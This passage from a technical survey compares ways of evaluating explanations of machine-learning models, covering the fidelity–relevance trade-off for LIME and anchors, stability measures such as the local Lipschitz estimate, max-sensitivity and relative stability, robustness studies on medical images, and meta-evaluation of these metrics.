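| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
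| Cancer drug response | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.038 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets, but its relevance error was higher on 15, typically by a factor of about 1.3, and tied on the other. The results vary a lot between inputs, so the consistency across datasets is better evidence than the result on any one dataset.

The two rankings differ because LIME can accept a large miss at the explained input in return for a better average elsewhere. The further it missed, the larger its advantage in fidelity over the constrained surrogates (the correlation was 0.92). A constrained surrogate can't make that exchange. It outputs the correct value for the explained input, and so also for every neighbour in the same group. If the model treats many of those neighbours differently, the surrogate is wrong about them, and this raises its fidelity error too. Koriche and colleagues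 use this to prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

for any constrained surrogate with k features, where a larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood. With their settings the factor was 4.79. LIME's relevance error on the cancer dataset was 5.22 times its fidelity error, which exceeds the limit.

Koriche and colleagues designed their method to improve relevance, so it is unsurprising that it scores best on that measure. Relevance is also closer to what an applicant wants from a list of five reasons, which is the facts that decided her own case. Someone who wants to predict how the model treats similar people would have reason to prefer LIME, which has a lower fidelity error.

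### Rules that cover fewer cases

If a reader only needs to know what settled the case, the explanation doesn't need weights at all. An anchor is a rule, such as "short credit history and high credit use", that is nearly sufficient for the model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced the method two years after LIME. Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision = P( f(z) = f(x) given that z satisfies A )

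coverage = P( z satisfies A )

Precision is how often the model's output stays the same when the rule holds, and coverage is how often the rule applies. For classifiers, relevance error is essentially one minus precision. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the aim as finding the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a set precision with high probability. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the standard software for text instead looks for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 0.95, because shorter rules tend to have wider coverage and coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate. The software estimates precision by sampling.

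Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores 4 or more in the loan model, and each problem is present half of the time. These are some of the rules for the applicant with all four problems:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 62.5% | 50% |
| Short history and delinquency | 75% | 25% |
| Short history and high credit use | 100% | 25% |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 100% | 25% |

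A rule needs only two features to have no exceptions, whereas the best two-feature linear surrogate had an error of 3. The rule achieves this by leaving out more, including the size of the score and any information about the 75% of applicants it doesn't cover. It also doesn't tell the applicant what to change. If she learns only of the last rule and fixes both problems it lists, the bank will still refuse her, because her credit history and credit use are enough for a refusal on their own.

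A more precise rule can need more conditions. A rule that lists every feature is always perfectly precise, and Koriche and colleagues point out that the anchors method keeps adding conditions until it reaches its precision threshold, with no guarantee on the final size. Probabilistic sufficient explanations let the designer fix the length instead and minimise the share of exceptions. In an invented loan case from Koriche and colleagues, a rule needs six conditions to guarantee approval, while a rule using only income and debt ratio has exceptions in 2% of cases. Finding the best short rule is computationally hard even for a decision tree, so practical methods may return a longer rule than necessary. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) instead starts from a LIME or anchor explanation of a text and finds the fewest extra words that would make it hold without exception.

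In the 2018 user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations. An anchor's stated condition probably helps because readers can use it to tell when the explanation doesn't apply, which they can't do with a list of weights.

### When a short explanation costs nothing

The trade-off disappears if the model uses few features. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, and limited LIME's explanations to ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of the words the models used. A single dominant feature has the same effect. In White's experiments on a protein dataset, a tree using one feature per label had an AUC of at least 0.993. Training can also push a model towards attributions with only a few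 large scores.

A better vocabulary can make an explanation both shorter and more faithful. Three terms explain the loan model with zero error if one of them is "short history *and* high credit use", whereas an explanation with four separate features has an error of 1. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of image patches can't explain this model, although a person could explain it in a few words.

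Many explanations also aren't the most faithful available for their size. In Koriche and colleagues' tests, LIME didn't have to satisfy the matching rule, but in 56 of the 160 cases it was less faithful than the constrained surrogate with the same size limit. So a loss of fidelity is unavoidable only when the vocabulary is fixed, the explanation is already the most faithful of its size, and the model depends on more than the size limit allows.

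### Using a simple model from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should use models they can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and that one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong for the other 10%. A model that people can understand is its own explanation, so this mismatch doesn't arise. She also disputed that simple models are usually less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features.

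One reply is that a simpler model may be less accurate. In White's experiments, logistic regression scored below the best of five more complex classifiers on all five datasets, by 0.012 to 0.058 in F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). Gaps this small give Rudin's view some support, but a logistic regression model isn't necessarily short, and one of the datasets had 1,001 features. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds of features matter, even if they can see every weight. Any summary of such a model has to leave something out, which again reduces fidelity.

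Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted a method that would work on any model, since many of the best classifiers weren't interpretable. Their argument is strongest for images and language, where a few readable rules can't replace those classifiers. The apartment experiments showed that seeing a simple model's weights can make people worse at catching its mistakes, so transparency doesn't guarantee better decisions.

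For tabular data, a designer can check whether the argument applies by training a simple model alongside the complex one and comparing their errors on new cases. If the errors are nearly the same, there is little reason to accept an explanation that is only approximately right.

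## How much an explanation changes between similar inputs

An explanation can be short and faithful for one loan applicant but change completely for another whose file is almost the same. Measuring this requires a way to compare two explanations and a way to combine many comparisons into one score. Several formulas exist for each, and the choice of formula can determine which explanation method appears most stable.

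### Three measures of stability

In these formulas, E(x) is the list of scores that explains the input x, x′ is a similar input, r is the radius of the neighbourhood, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary (Euclidean) length.

The **local Lipschitz estimate**, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, is the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within r of x

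A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look for the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. They compare x only with nearby inputs, because there is no reason to expect very different inputs to have similar explanations.

**Max-sensitivity**, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

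S_max(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖, over all x′ within r of x

**Average sensitivity**, from Bhatt and colleagues, takes the mean over the neighbourhood instead of the maximum. D can be any distance between explanations:

S_avg(x) = mean of D(E(x), E(x′)), over x′ within r of x

The ratio shows how abruptly an explanation changes, while max-sensitivity shows only how much it changes. Suppose one explanation changes steadily, reaching a change of 0.4 at the edge of a neighbourhood of radius 0.1. Another jumps by 0.4 at a distance of 0.001 and then stays the same. Max-sensitivity is 0.4 for both, but the ratio is 4 for the steady explanation and 400 for the one that jumps.

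Both measures depend on the single worst neighbour, and Subhash and colleagues warn that a few outliers can determine the result. If the explanations for 1% of neighbours are at a distance of 1 from the original explanation and the rest are at 0.01, max-sensitivity is 1 and average sensitivity is 0.02. The average describes what usually happens but may hide a serious problem for a few people.

The ratio can also be very large when there is no serious problem. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The gradient of such a network is constant within a region and jumps at its border. For the one-feature model max(0, x), the slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it. At x = 0.001, the slope differs by 1 from that of a neighbour just below zero, so the ratio is about 1,000. At x = 0.000001 it is about a million, and it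 grows without limit as x approaches the border. Max-sensitivity is 1 in each case, and it is always finite if the scores are bounded.

Yeh and colleagues also show that max-sensitivity can't exceed r times the ratio, so a low ratio guarantees a low max-sensitivity. But a high ratio may only mean that the input is close to a border.

All three measures depend on the size of the scores. If one method's scores are ten times as large as another's, its explanations will seem to change ten times as much. Relative stability, a later measure, uses percentage changes for this reason.

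### Comparing two explanations

Suppose two applicants' inputs are 0.05 apart, and a method gives the attribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for one and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for the other. There are three common ways to compare these attributions.

**Euclidean distance** is √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0²) = 0.42. Dividing by 0.05 gives a ratio of 8.5.

**Spearman rank correlation** uses only the order of the features. If dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks, and n is the number of features, then without ties

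ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation ρ is 1 when two explanations rank the features in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Here two features swap places, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring features that both lists contain. Here the top-1 overlap is 0 because the main reason has changed, but the top-2 overlap is 1 because both lists have the same top two features. The explanation would therefore seem unstable to an applicant who hears only the main reason, but not to one who hears the top two in no particular order.

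Two more pairs of attributions show what each comparison misses:

| Change in attribution | Distance | Rank correlation | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.34 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.35, 0.34, 0.31) to (0.34, 0.35, 0.31) | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, every score halves, so the distance is large even though the order and proportions stay the same. In the third row, two nearly equal features swap places. The distance is tiny, but the other measures are exactly as bad as in the first row. Rank measures can therefore exaggerate instability when several features are about equally important.

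Rank correlation also becomes less sensitive to small changes as the number of features grows. If the top two features swap places, the correlation is 0.5 with three features but 0.99 with ten. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, so the correlation can be high even when the ranks of the few most important pixels change.

In heat maps for images, moving the credit by one pixel rarely matters to a person. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, propose a measure that allows for this. They average each map over 3 × 3 blocks of pixels, rescale it to add up to 1, and subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps (a distance between probability distributions) from 1. If all the credit moves from one pixel to the next, the top-1 overlap is 0 but this spatial agreement is 0.67. They also use SSIM,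 an index of how similar two pictures are in brightness, contrast and structure.

### The measuring procedure

1. **Choose the neighbourhood.** The features need a common scale, because a distance of 0.1 means something different for a feature that runs from 0 to 1 than for an income in dollars. The shape matters too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let every feature move by up to 0.1 separately, because such a box is easier to search than a ball. For a picture of 784 pixels, that allows a total Euclidean distance of 2.8.

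2. **Decide whether the prediction must stay the same.** Bhatt and colleagues count only neighbours with the same output, so that a changed explanation can't simply be due to a changed decision. The same decision can still hide a different score, though. In the loan model, an applicant with all four problems scores 9.5, and one who differs only in having a long credit history scores 5.5. A bank that refuses anyone at 4 or above refuses both, but the SHAP value for credit use falls from 2 to 0, as it should.

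3. **Generate the perturbations.** The evaluator can add random noise, search for the neighbour with the largest effect, or take real neighbours from a dataset. For images, the changes can imitate ordinary faults. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* uses six that shouldn't affect a diagnosis: small changes in brightness, contrast and gamma, slight blur, JPEG compression, and halving the resolution.

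4. **Explain each perturbed input** with the same method, baseline and settings.

5. **Compare each explanation with the original.** *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, suggests slight rotations and shifts as perturbations, to imitate a patient who moves. If the image shifts by ten pixels, a good heat map shifts with it, so the evaluator has to move the map back before comparing pixels.

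6. **Summarise by the maximum or the mean.** Random samples give an unbiased estimate of the mean, but the largest change in a sample is usually smaller than the true maximum. If 1% of the neighbourhood has a very different explanation, 50 random samples miss it entirely about 60% of the time, while 500 samples miss it less than 1% of the time.

For categorical data and counts, explanations should be compared between real records, because a small numerical change can create an impossible one. Adding 0.05 to a temperature makes sense, but adding it to a person's number of past delinquencies does not. A model will still produce an output for the altered record, and a method will explain it, but the result applies to no actual person. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used only real records when they tested explanations on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They still took the largest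 ratio of change in explanation to change in input, but compared each record only with others within a set radius in the test set of about 600.

This version needs no search, but it can detect instability only between records in the data. Adding records can raise the estimate even if the model and the explanation method stay the same. The radius must also be large enough to include neighbours. If every feature is 0 or 1, two different records are at least 1 apart, so a radius below 1 includes none.

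### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, and occlusion covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. They searched within a radius of 0.1 for the worst neighbour using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. Each search was limited to 200 calls to the explanation method, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run.

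The first experiment used two classifiers of synthetic data with two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for the linear classifier. For the other, a small neural network, their explanations varied a lot between some neighbouring points, and the two methods often disagreed.

They next tested LIME and SHAP on random forests, which combine many decision trees, using standard tabular datasets. They left out the other methods because those needed access to a network's gradients or activations. In the Boston housing data, they found two extremely similar records with considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, they used logistic regression and the version of the measure based on real neighbours.

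The third experiment tested all seven methods on a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. Random noise barely changed the network's predicted probability, but it changed the explanations considerably, and sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then searched for the worst neighbours of 100 digits. Every method was unstable. LIME was the least stable, which they thought was because it scores a few whole patches of the image. The searches probably underestimated the maximum instability, because they had 784 pixels to vary and at most 200 tries.

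The last experiment used a ResNet, a much larger network that classified photographs. This experiment produced the two bull mastiff images that had almost the same prediction but very different gradient explanations. The search was too slow to run on more than a few photographs of this size, so the experiment shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that most methods weren't robust, and that perturbation-based methods, which query the model with altered inputs, were less stable than gradient-based ones. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP can't explain this ranking, because a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, which makes a method look more stable. Differences in the size of the scores might partly explain the ranking.

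For SHAP, at least, the ranking doesn't hold generally. These are Yeh and colleagues' 2019 results for max-sensitivity (lower is more stable), where "square removal" is an attribution that they designed to predict the effect of deleting square patches:

| Method | Digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Large photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
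| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.93 | not tested |
| Square removal | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

SHAP was more stable than both gradient-based methods on both datasets where it was tested, and it was the most stable of the six methods in Bhatt and colleagues' sepsis experiment. Square removal was the most stable method on digits but the least stable on large photographs, so a method's stability on one dataset does not reliably predict its stability on another. The case against LIME is stronger, since it was the least stable method in the 2018 digit experiment and neither later comparison included it.

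### Ordinary noise in medical images

A search for the similar input that changes an explanation most may find an image that no camera would produce. Two studies from 2026 instead measured how explanations change under the kinds of noise and compression that clinics might encounter.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) trained four networks to detect malaria in images of blood cells. They explained the networks with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine a network's internal feature maps into a coarse heat map. They added random noise, black and white specks, or blur to the images at six levels of severity, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the heat maps before and after.

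The correlation stayed above 0.90 under mild corruption and fell as the corruption became more severe. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, the heat map still marked the same region, though more faintly and over a wider area. At 0.5, it had moved well away from that region. Blur did less damage than the other two types of corruption, probably because it preserves the rough shape of the parasite.

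Results under severe noise are little help in judging the explanation method, because the networks themselves were failing. EfficientNet's accuracy approached 50% under the heaviest Gaussian noise, which is no better than guessing between infected and healthy. Moderate noise is more worrying, because accuracy often held up at levels where the heat maps had already started to change, so a clinician could see a correct prediction with a misleading map. The networks' confidence fell sooner than their accuracy, and the stability of the maps roughly followed confidence. Kanamugire and Djoumessi, who report these results, recommend that a person review images that are very noisy or classified with low confidence, and that nobody rely on the heat map as a second check.

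Repetto and colleagues tested ten explanation methods and eight networks on images of skin lesions, retinas and chests. These are their results for ResNet50 on skin lesions. Its accuracy on clean images was 0.91. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Measure | Method | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
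| Accuracy of the network | – | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Spatial agreement (higher is more stable) | Grad-CAM++ | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| SSIM (higher is more stable) | Grad-CAM++ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Euclidean distance (lower is more stable) | Grad-CAM++ | 9.3 | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| | SmoothGrad | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Under compression and speckle noise, Grad-CAM++ is more stable than SmoothGrad by spatial agreement and SSIM, but much less stable by Euclidean distance. This is probably because Grad-CAM++ highlights broad regions, so a modest change affects many pixels and adds up to a large distance. The ranking of the two methods for transformers, another type of network, also depended on the measure. For one transformer under compression, LibraGrad had the better spatial agreement (0.79 against 0.59), but AttnLRP had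 the better SSIM (0.76 against 0.42).

Compression and speckle noise also lowered accuracy by 14 and 18 points, so some of the change in the explanations must reflect changed predictions. Lowering the contrast is a cleaner test because it hardly changed accuracy. Repetto and colleagues say that explanations still changed considerably, which is true of SmoothGrad, with an SSIM of 0.62, but much less so of Grad-CAM++, with 0.95. The amount of change also depended on the network. With lower contrast, Grad-CAM's SSIM was 0.92 on ResNet50 but 0.60 on ConvNeXt, whose accuracy didn't fall.

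### A reliability index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, convert the average change in an explanation into a score between 0 and 1. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) has separate components for duplicated features, successive versions of a model, shifts in the data, and consecutive moments in a time series. The component for small input changes is ERI-S. It adds random Gaussian noise δ to the input and computes

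Δ(x) = mean of d(E(x), E(x + δ))

ERI-S(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

where d is a distance between explanations. An average change of 0.42 gives a score of 0.70, and no change gives 1. On a ResNet-18 that classified small photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.9921, which corresponds to an average change of about 0.008. Sengupta and colleagues caution that these stable explanations mostly highlighted edges and may not have been faithful.

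Scores may not be comparable even when they all range from 0 to 1. Multiplying every attribution by ten raises a change of 0.42 to 4.2 and lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.19. Random explanations changed by an average of 7.1 on brain recordings and 32.6 on motion sensor data, although they were equally meaningless on both. The difference probably arises because distances grow with the number of features.

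Sengupta and colleagues ranked explanation methods using each of three distances and got almost identical rankings, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. Similar agreement can't be assumed for heat maps, because Repetto and colleagues found that the choice of comparison reversed the order.

Some of the published ERI results also need careful interpretation. One method, MCIR, has an average change of exactly zero by construction, so its perfect score isn't an experimental finding. The reported change for SHAP between versions of the motion-sensor model is −0.29, which is impossible because an average distance can't be negative.

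Sengupta and colleagues also scored an explainer that returns the same list for every input. It got a perfect score for stability over time, while gradient × input got 0.21. But when they used each explainer's top features to make predictions, those from gradient × input accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome, and those from the constant explainer for none.

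## Stability scores that allow for the model's own changes, and how scores mislead

A stability score normally counts any change in an explanation against the method, even if the explanation changed because the model processed the inputs differently. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that comparing only inputs with the same predicted label doesn't solve this problem. They trained a small neural network on points arranged in circles and then slightly altered some test points. The predicted label stayed the same, but for some altered points the network's internal values were close to those of the opposite class. An accurate explanation should change when a point is altered in this way, and the local Lipschitz estimate would penalise that change.

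### Relative stability

Agarwal and colleagues proposed **relative stability**, which has three versions. Each starts with the percentage change in the explanation, worked out feature by feature:

C = ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖

It then divides C by the change in the input, in the model's internal values h, or in its output f before the model converts that output into a label:

relative input stability = max C / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

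relative representation stability = max C / ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖

relative output stability = max C / ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

The maximum is over nearby inputs with the same label, and the denominator has a small minimum value to prevent division by zero. Despite the names, lower scores mean more stable explanations.

The input version is the local Lipschitz estimate in percentages, so it doesn't account for changes in the model. The other two allow a larger change in the explanation where the model changes more. The two loan applicants who differ only in credit history have outputs of 9.5 and 5.5. Their SHAP values change from (2, 2, 3, 2.5) to (0, 0, 3, 2.5), so C is 1.41, and dividing by the output change of 4 gives 0.35. If the explanation had changed this much while the output changed by only 0.1, the result would be 14.

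Relative output stability gives an accurate explanation a poor score when two inputs get the same output for different reasons. Relative representation stability is meant to handle this case, but the evaluator needs access to the model's internals and has to choose a layer. For their neural network, Agarwal and colleagues used the first hidden layer's values before the activation function is applied. These values are a linear function of the input, so they are only indirect evidence of how the network processes that input.

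They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of three tabular datasets (German credit records, COMPAS and census data on incomes), then sampled 100 test records per dataset and made 50 perturbed copies of each record. They compared seven methods, including a control that assigned random scores. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output versions of the stability score, by 12.7% on average.

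The settings probably helped SmoothGrad. Its own noise and the test's noise were both set to 0.05, so SmoothGrad averaged over much the same neighbourhood that the test sampled. Its lead might be smaller for larger perturbations.

Percentage changes also create a problem of their own, because a feature with a tiny score can dominate the result. Both rows of this table start from the attribution (0.6, 0.399, 0.001):

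| New attribution | Euclidean distance | Percentage change, C |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) | 0.013 | 9.0 |
| (0.399, 0.6, 0.001) | 0.28 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the third feature goes from 0.001 to 0.01, a relative change of 9. Nobody would notice this change, but it counts 15 times as much as the one in the second row, where the main reason changes. If a score starts at exactly zero, C is undefined.

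Dividing by the length of the whole explanation avoids this. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, scales every explanation to length 1 before comparing them. The two changes then measure about 0.02 and 0.39, which puts them in the sensible order.

Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, instead tests whether explanations and predictions respond to the same parts of an image. The procedure hides random patches thousands of times, estimates how strongly each patch affects the prediction and the explanation, and correlates the two sets of estimates. On handwritten digits, most methods scored above 0.6. On small photographs, with a larger network, layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.61 to −0.01, the level of a random explanation, and DeepLIFT did best with 0.35. A constant explanation shouldn't do well on this measure, because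 it doesn't change when the prediction does. But hiding patches makes large, unnatural changes to an image, so the results may not apply to small changes.

### Astuteness and smooth models

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replace the worst case with a probability. The **astuteness** of an explanation method is the probability that two nearby inputs from the data get explanations within a set bound:

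A = P( ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖ given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r )

An astuteness of 0.9 means that 90% of nearby pairs satisfy the bound λ. As with average sensitivity, a single extreme pair has little effect on the score.

Khan and colleagues also prove that smooth models lead to astute explanations for several methods. A SHAP value is an average of differences between the model's output with a feature and its output without it. If the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs, each output in a difference can change by at most that much, so the SHAP value can change by at most 2L times the distance. For a list of d SHAP values, the limit is 2√d × L times the distance. If the model is this smooth for only some nearby pairs of inputs, the limit also holds only with some probability, which may be lower than the share of pairs for which the model is smooth because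 SHAP queries the model with features removed.

The limit is 4L for the four loan features but 56L for a digit image of 784 pixels, so it can be too loose to be useful. The experiments still support the general idea, since all three methods tested became more astute when Khan and colleagues constrained L more tightly while training a network.

The result doesn't extend to every method. The model max(0, x) is smooth in this sense, but its gradient jumps at zero. LIME's software for tabular data can sort each feature into ranges. Two inputs in the same ranges then get the same explanation, but two almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary may get completely different ones, no matter how smooth the model is.

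Khan and colleagues compared astuteness with the relative input stability scores published by OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods. They measured astuteness as the area under its curve as λ goes from 0.1 to 1.1.

| Model and dataset | Astuteness, SHAP / LIME (higher is better) | Relative input stability, SHAP / LIME (lower is better) | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, synthetic | 0.198 / 0.379 | 5.96 / 5.53 | Yes |
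| Neural network, home equity loans | 0.130 / 0.506 | 1.57 / 1.19 | Yes |
| Neural network, COMPAS | 0.276 / 0.515 | 4.24 / 4.49 | No |
| Neural network, income | 0.085 / 0.206 | 1.98 / 1.79 | Yes |
| Logistic regression, synthetic | 0.209 / 0.029 | 5.67 / 9.35 | Yes |
| Logistic regression, home equity loans | 0.177 / 0.045 | 1.46 / 4.53 | Yes |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 0.160 / 0.352 | 3.12 / 4.24 | No |
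| Logistic regression, income | 0.114 / 0.042 | 1.86 / 1.72 | No |

Astuteness and relative stability give the same winner in only five of eight cases, and chance alone would give four on average. Khan and colleagues nevertheless say that the two measures generally agree. The measures may differ partly because astuteness depends on the size of the scores, while relative stability uses percentages.

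### How settings change the score

Papers can use the same name for different measures. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, defines max-sensitivity in the usual way, as the largest change in the explanation. *FRInGe* divides the change by the size of the perturbation, so its max-sensitivity is a local Lipschitz estimate.

The same radius r can also produce neighbourhoods of very different sizes. Both papers add random noise between −r and r to each input value, so for an input with d values, the typical Euclidean length of the noise is r√(d/3). For a radius of 0.02, that is 0.023 for the four loan features but about 4.5 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. When Khan and colleagues tested their bounds, they set the radius to the median distance between training points. This made half of all pairs "nearby", a much looser use of the word than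 most users would expect.

The score also depends on the number of samples, because random samples usually miss the true maximum. *FRInGe* uses only 10 perturbations per input and warns that the result is not a worst-case bound. More samples tend to raise the score, so two maximums are comparable only if they come from the same number of samples.

The scaling of the data and the choice of distance can also change which explanation method scores best. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) compared explanations with the true feature contributions on 20 datasets. They could do this because they used logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log-odds split exactly into one contribution per feature. LIME was the most accurate by Euclidean and cosine similarity, but a method that shuffles one feature's values at a time was best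 by rank correlation. Rescaling the data also had a large effect, especially for logistic regression. This experiment measured accuracy, but stability scores rely on the same distances.

Unrealistic inputs are a problem for stability scores as well as fidelity scores. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues point out that with such inputs, an evaluator can't tell whether the model or the explanation has failed. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, therefore recommends noise that keeps images within the range the model was trained on.

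There is little evidence that stability scores match what people see as a change. Tan asked 21 people to rate explanations of image classifications from 0 to 10. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did well on both these ratings and Tan's measure. However, the study covered only five methods, and people rated how well each explanation showed the basis of a prediction, not how much two explanations differed. A better test would show people pairs of explanations and ask whether the main reasons had changed.

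### Adding stability and fidelity together

A single trust score is convenient, but it can hide serious faults. In August 2026, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, proposed one and tested it on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. The score is the average of two parts:

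robustness = 1 − mean Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and perturbed explanations

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features masked)| / |f(x)|

Before comparing two explanations, the procedure rescales the scores in each so that they add up to 1. This is impossible when every score is zero, which happened for some inputs when Ralinirina and colleagues used SHAP to explain XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. They therefore add a tiny constant to every score before rescaling. An all-zero explanation then becomes a list in which each of the 83 features has a share of 1/83. If the explanation of the perturbed input is also all zeros, it becomes the same list, and robustness is 1, the maximum.

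SHAP on XGBoost had the highest robustness in the study, 0.978. Its trust score of 0.799 was the third highest of the six for unregularised models. Ralinirina and colleagues recognise that these explanations are uninformative, and regard finding them as a success of the audit. But the error in the calculation exposed the problem, and the added constant turns that error into a high score.

The fidelity formula also seems to be reversed. The paper describes a value near 1 as meaning that masking the top features noticeably changes the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when nothing changes. The published figures fall as more features are masked, which fits the formula rather than the description. For the neural network, masking LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6% on average, while masking SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. LIME still got the better fidelity score, and its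 trust score was 0.812 against SHAP's 0.729. Reversing the fidelity part would put SHAP ahead on trust, with about 0.47 against LIME's 0.43.

Even if the formula were corrected, adding the two parts would still give a constant explanation with no fidelity a score of 0.5. Multiplying them would give it zero, and reporting them separately would show that it lacked fidelity.

Sengupta and colleagues also offer an optional way to combine the parts of their reliability index. In their benchmark, mutual information and HSIC scored as more reliable than gradient-based and Shapley methods. The first two measure statistical dependence across a whole dataset and don't explain individual predictions.

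### Testing the measures themselves

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large neural network's output, so researchers can't directly check whether a measure is valid. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) instead check whether the measure behaves consistently. Their software, MetaQuantus, adds noise to either the input or the network's weights. After slight noise, a good measure should give similar scores and rank explanation methods in the same order. After noise strong enough to change the prediction, the scores should be clearly worse.

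MetaQuantus averages the results into a score from 0 to 1. A fake measure that always returns the same numbers passes every test with slight noise and fails every test with strong noise, so it gets 0.5. The results for two stability measures should be read against that figure:

| Images | Max-sensitivity, overall | Lipschitz estimate, overall | Max-sensitivity: how often strong noise made the score worse (two tests) | Lipschitz estimate: the same |
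|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.65 | 0.74 | 73%, 1% | 75%, 79% |
| Clothing | 0.64 | 0.71 | 50%, 0.4% | 49%, 66% |
| Digits on photographs | 0.64 | 0.70 | 61%, 8% | 61%, 69% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 45%, 2% | 43%, 50% |

In one of the two tests, max-sensitivity scores changed a lot but almost never got worse, so explanations of the disrupted predictions must usually have looked more stable. This may be a fault in the test rather than in the measure, since a disrupted model can still have stable explanations. Either way, a good max-sensitivity score is not evidence that the model or its explanations make sense.

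Fidelity measures had a different problem. On ImageNet, a method kept its rank under slight noise only about a third of the time with the faithfulness correlation, which is no better than ranking the three methods at random. With max-sensitivity, it kept its rank over 90% of the time. Hedström and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they warn that even a consistent measure may not measure what it is supposed to.

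In *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover devised two further tests for average sensitivity and max-sensitivity. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) extends the tests to other stability measures and reports that only the local Lipschitz estimate passed both. That result fits the estimate's small lead in the MetaQuantus results.

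### Quantus and OpenXAI

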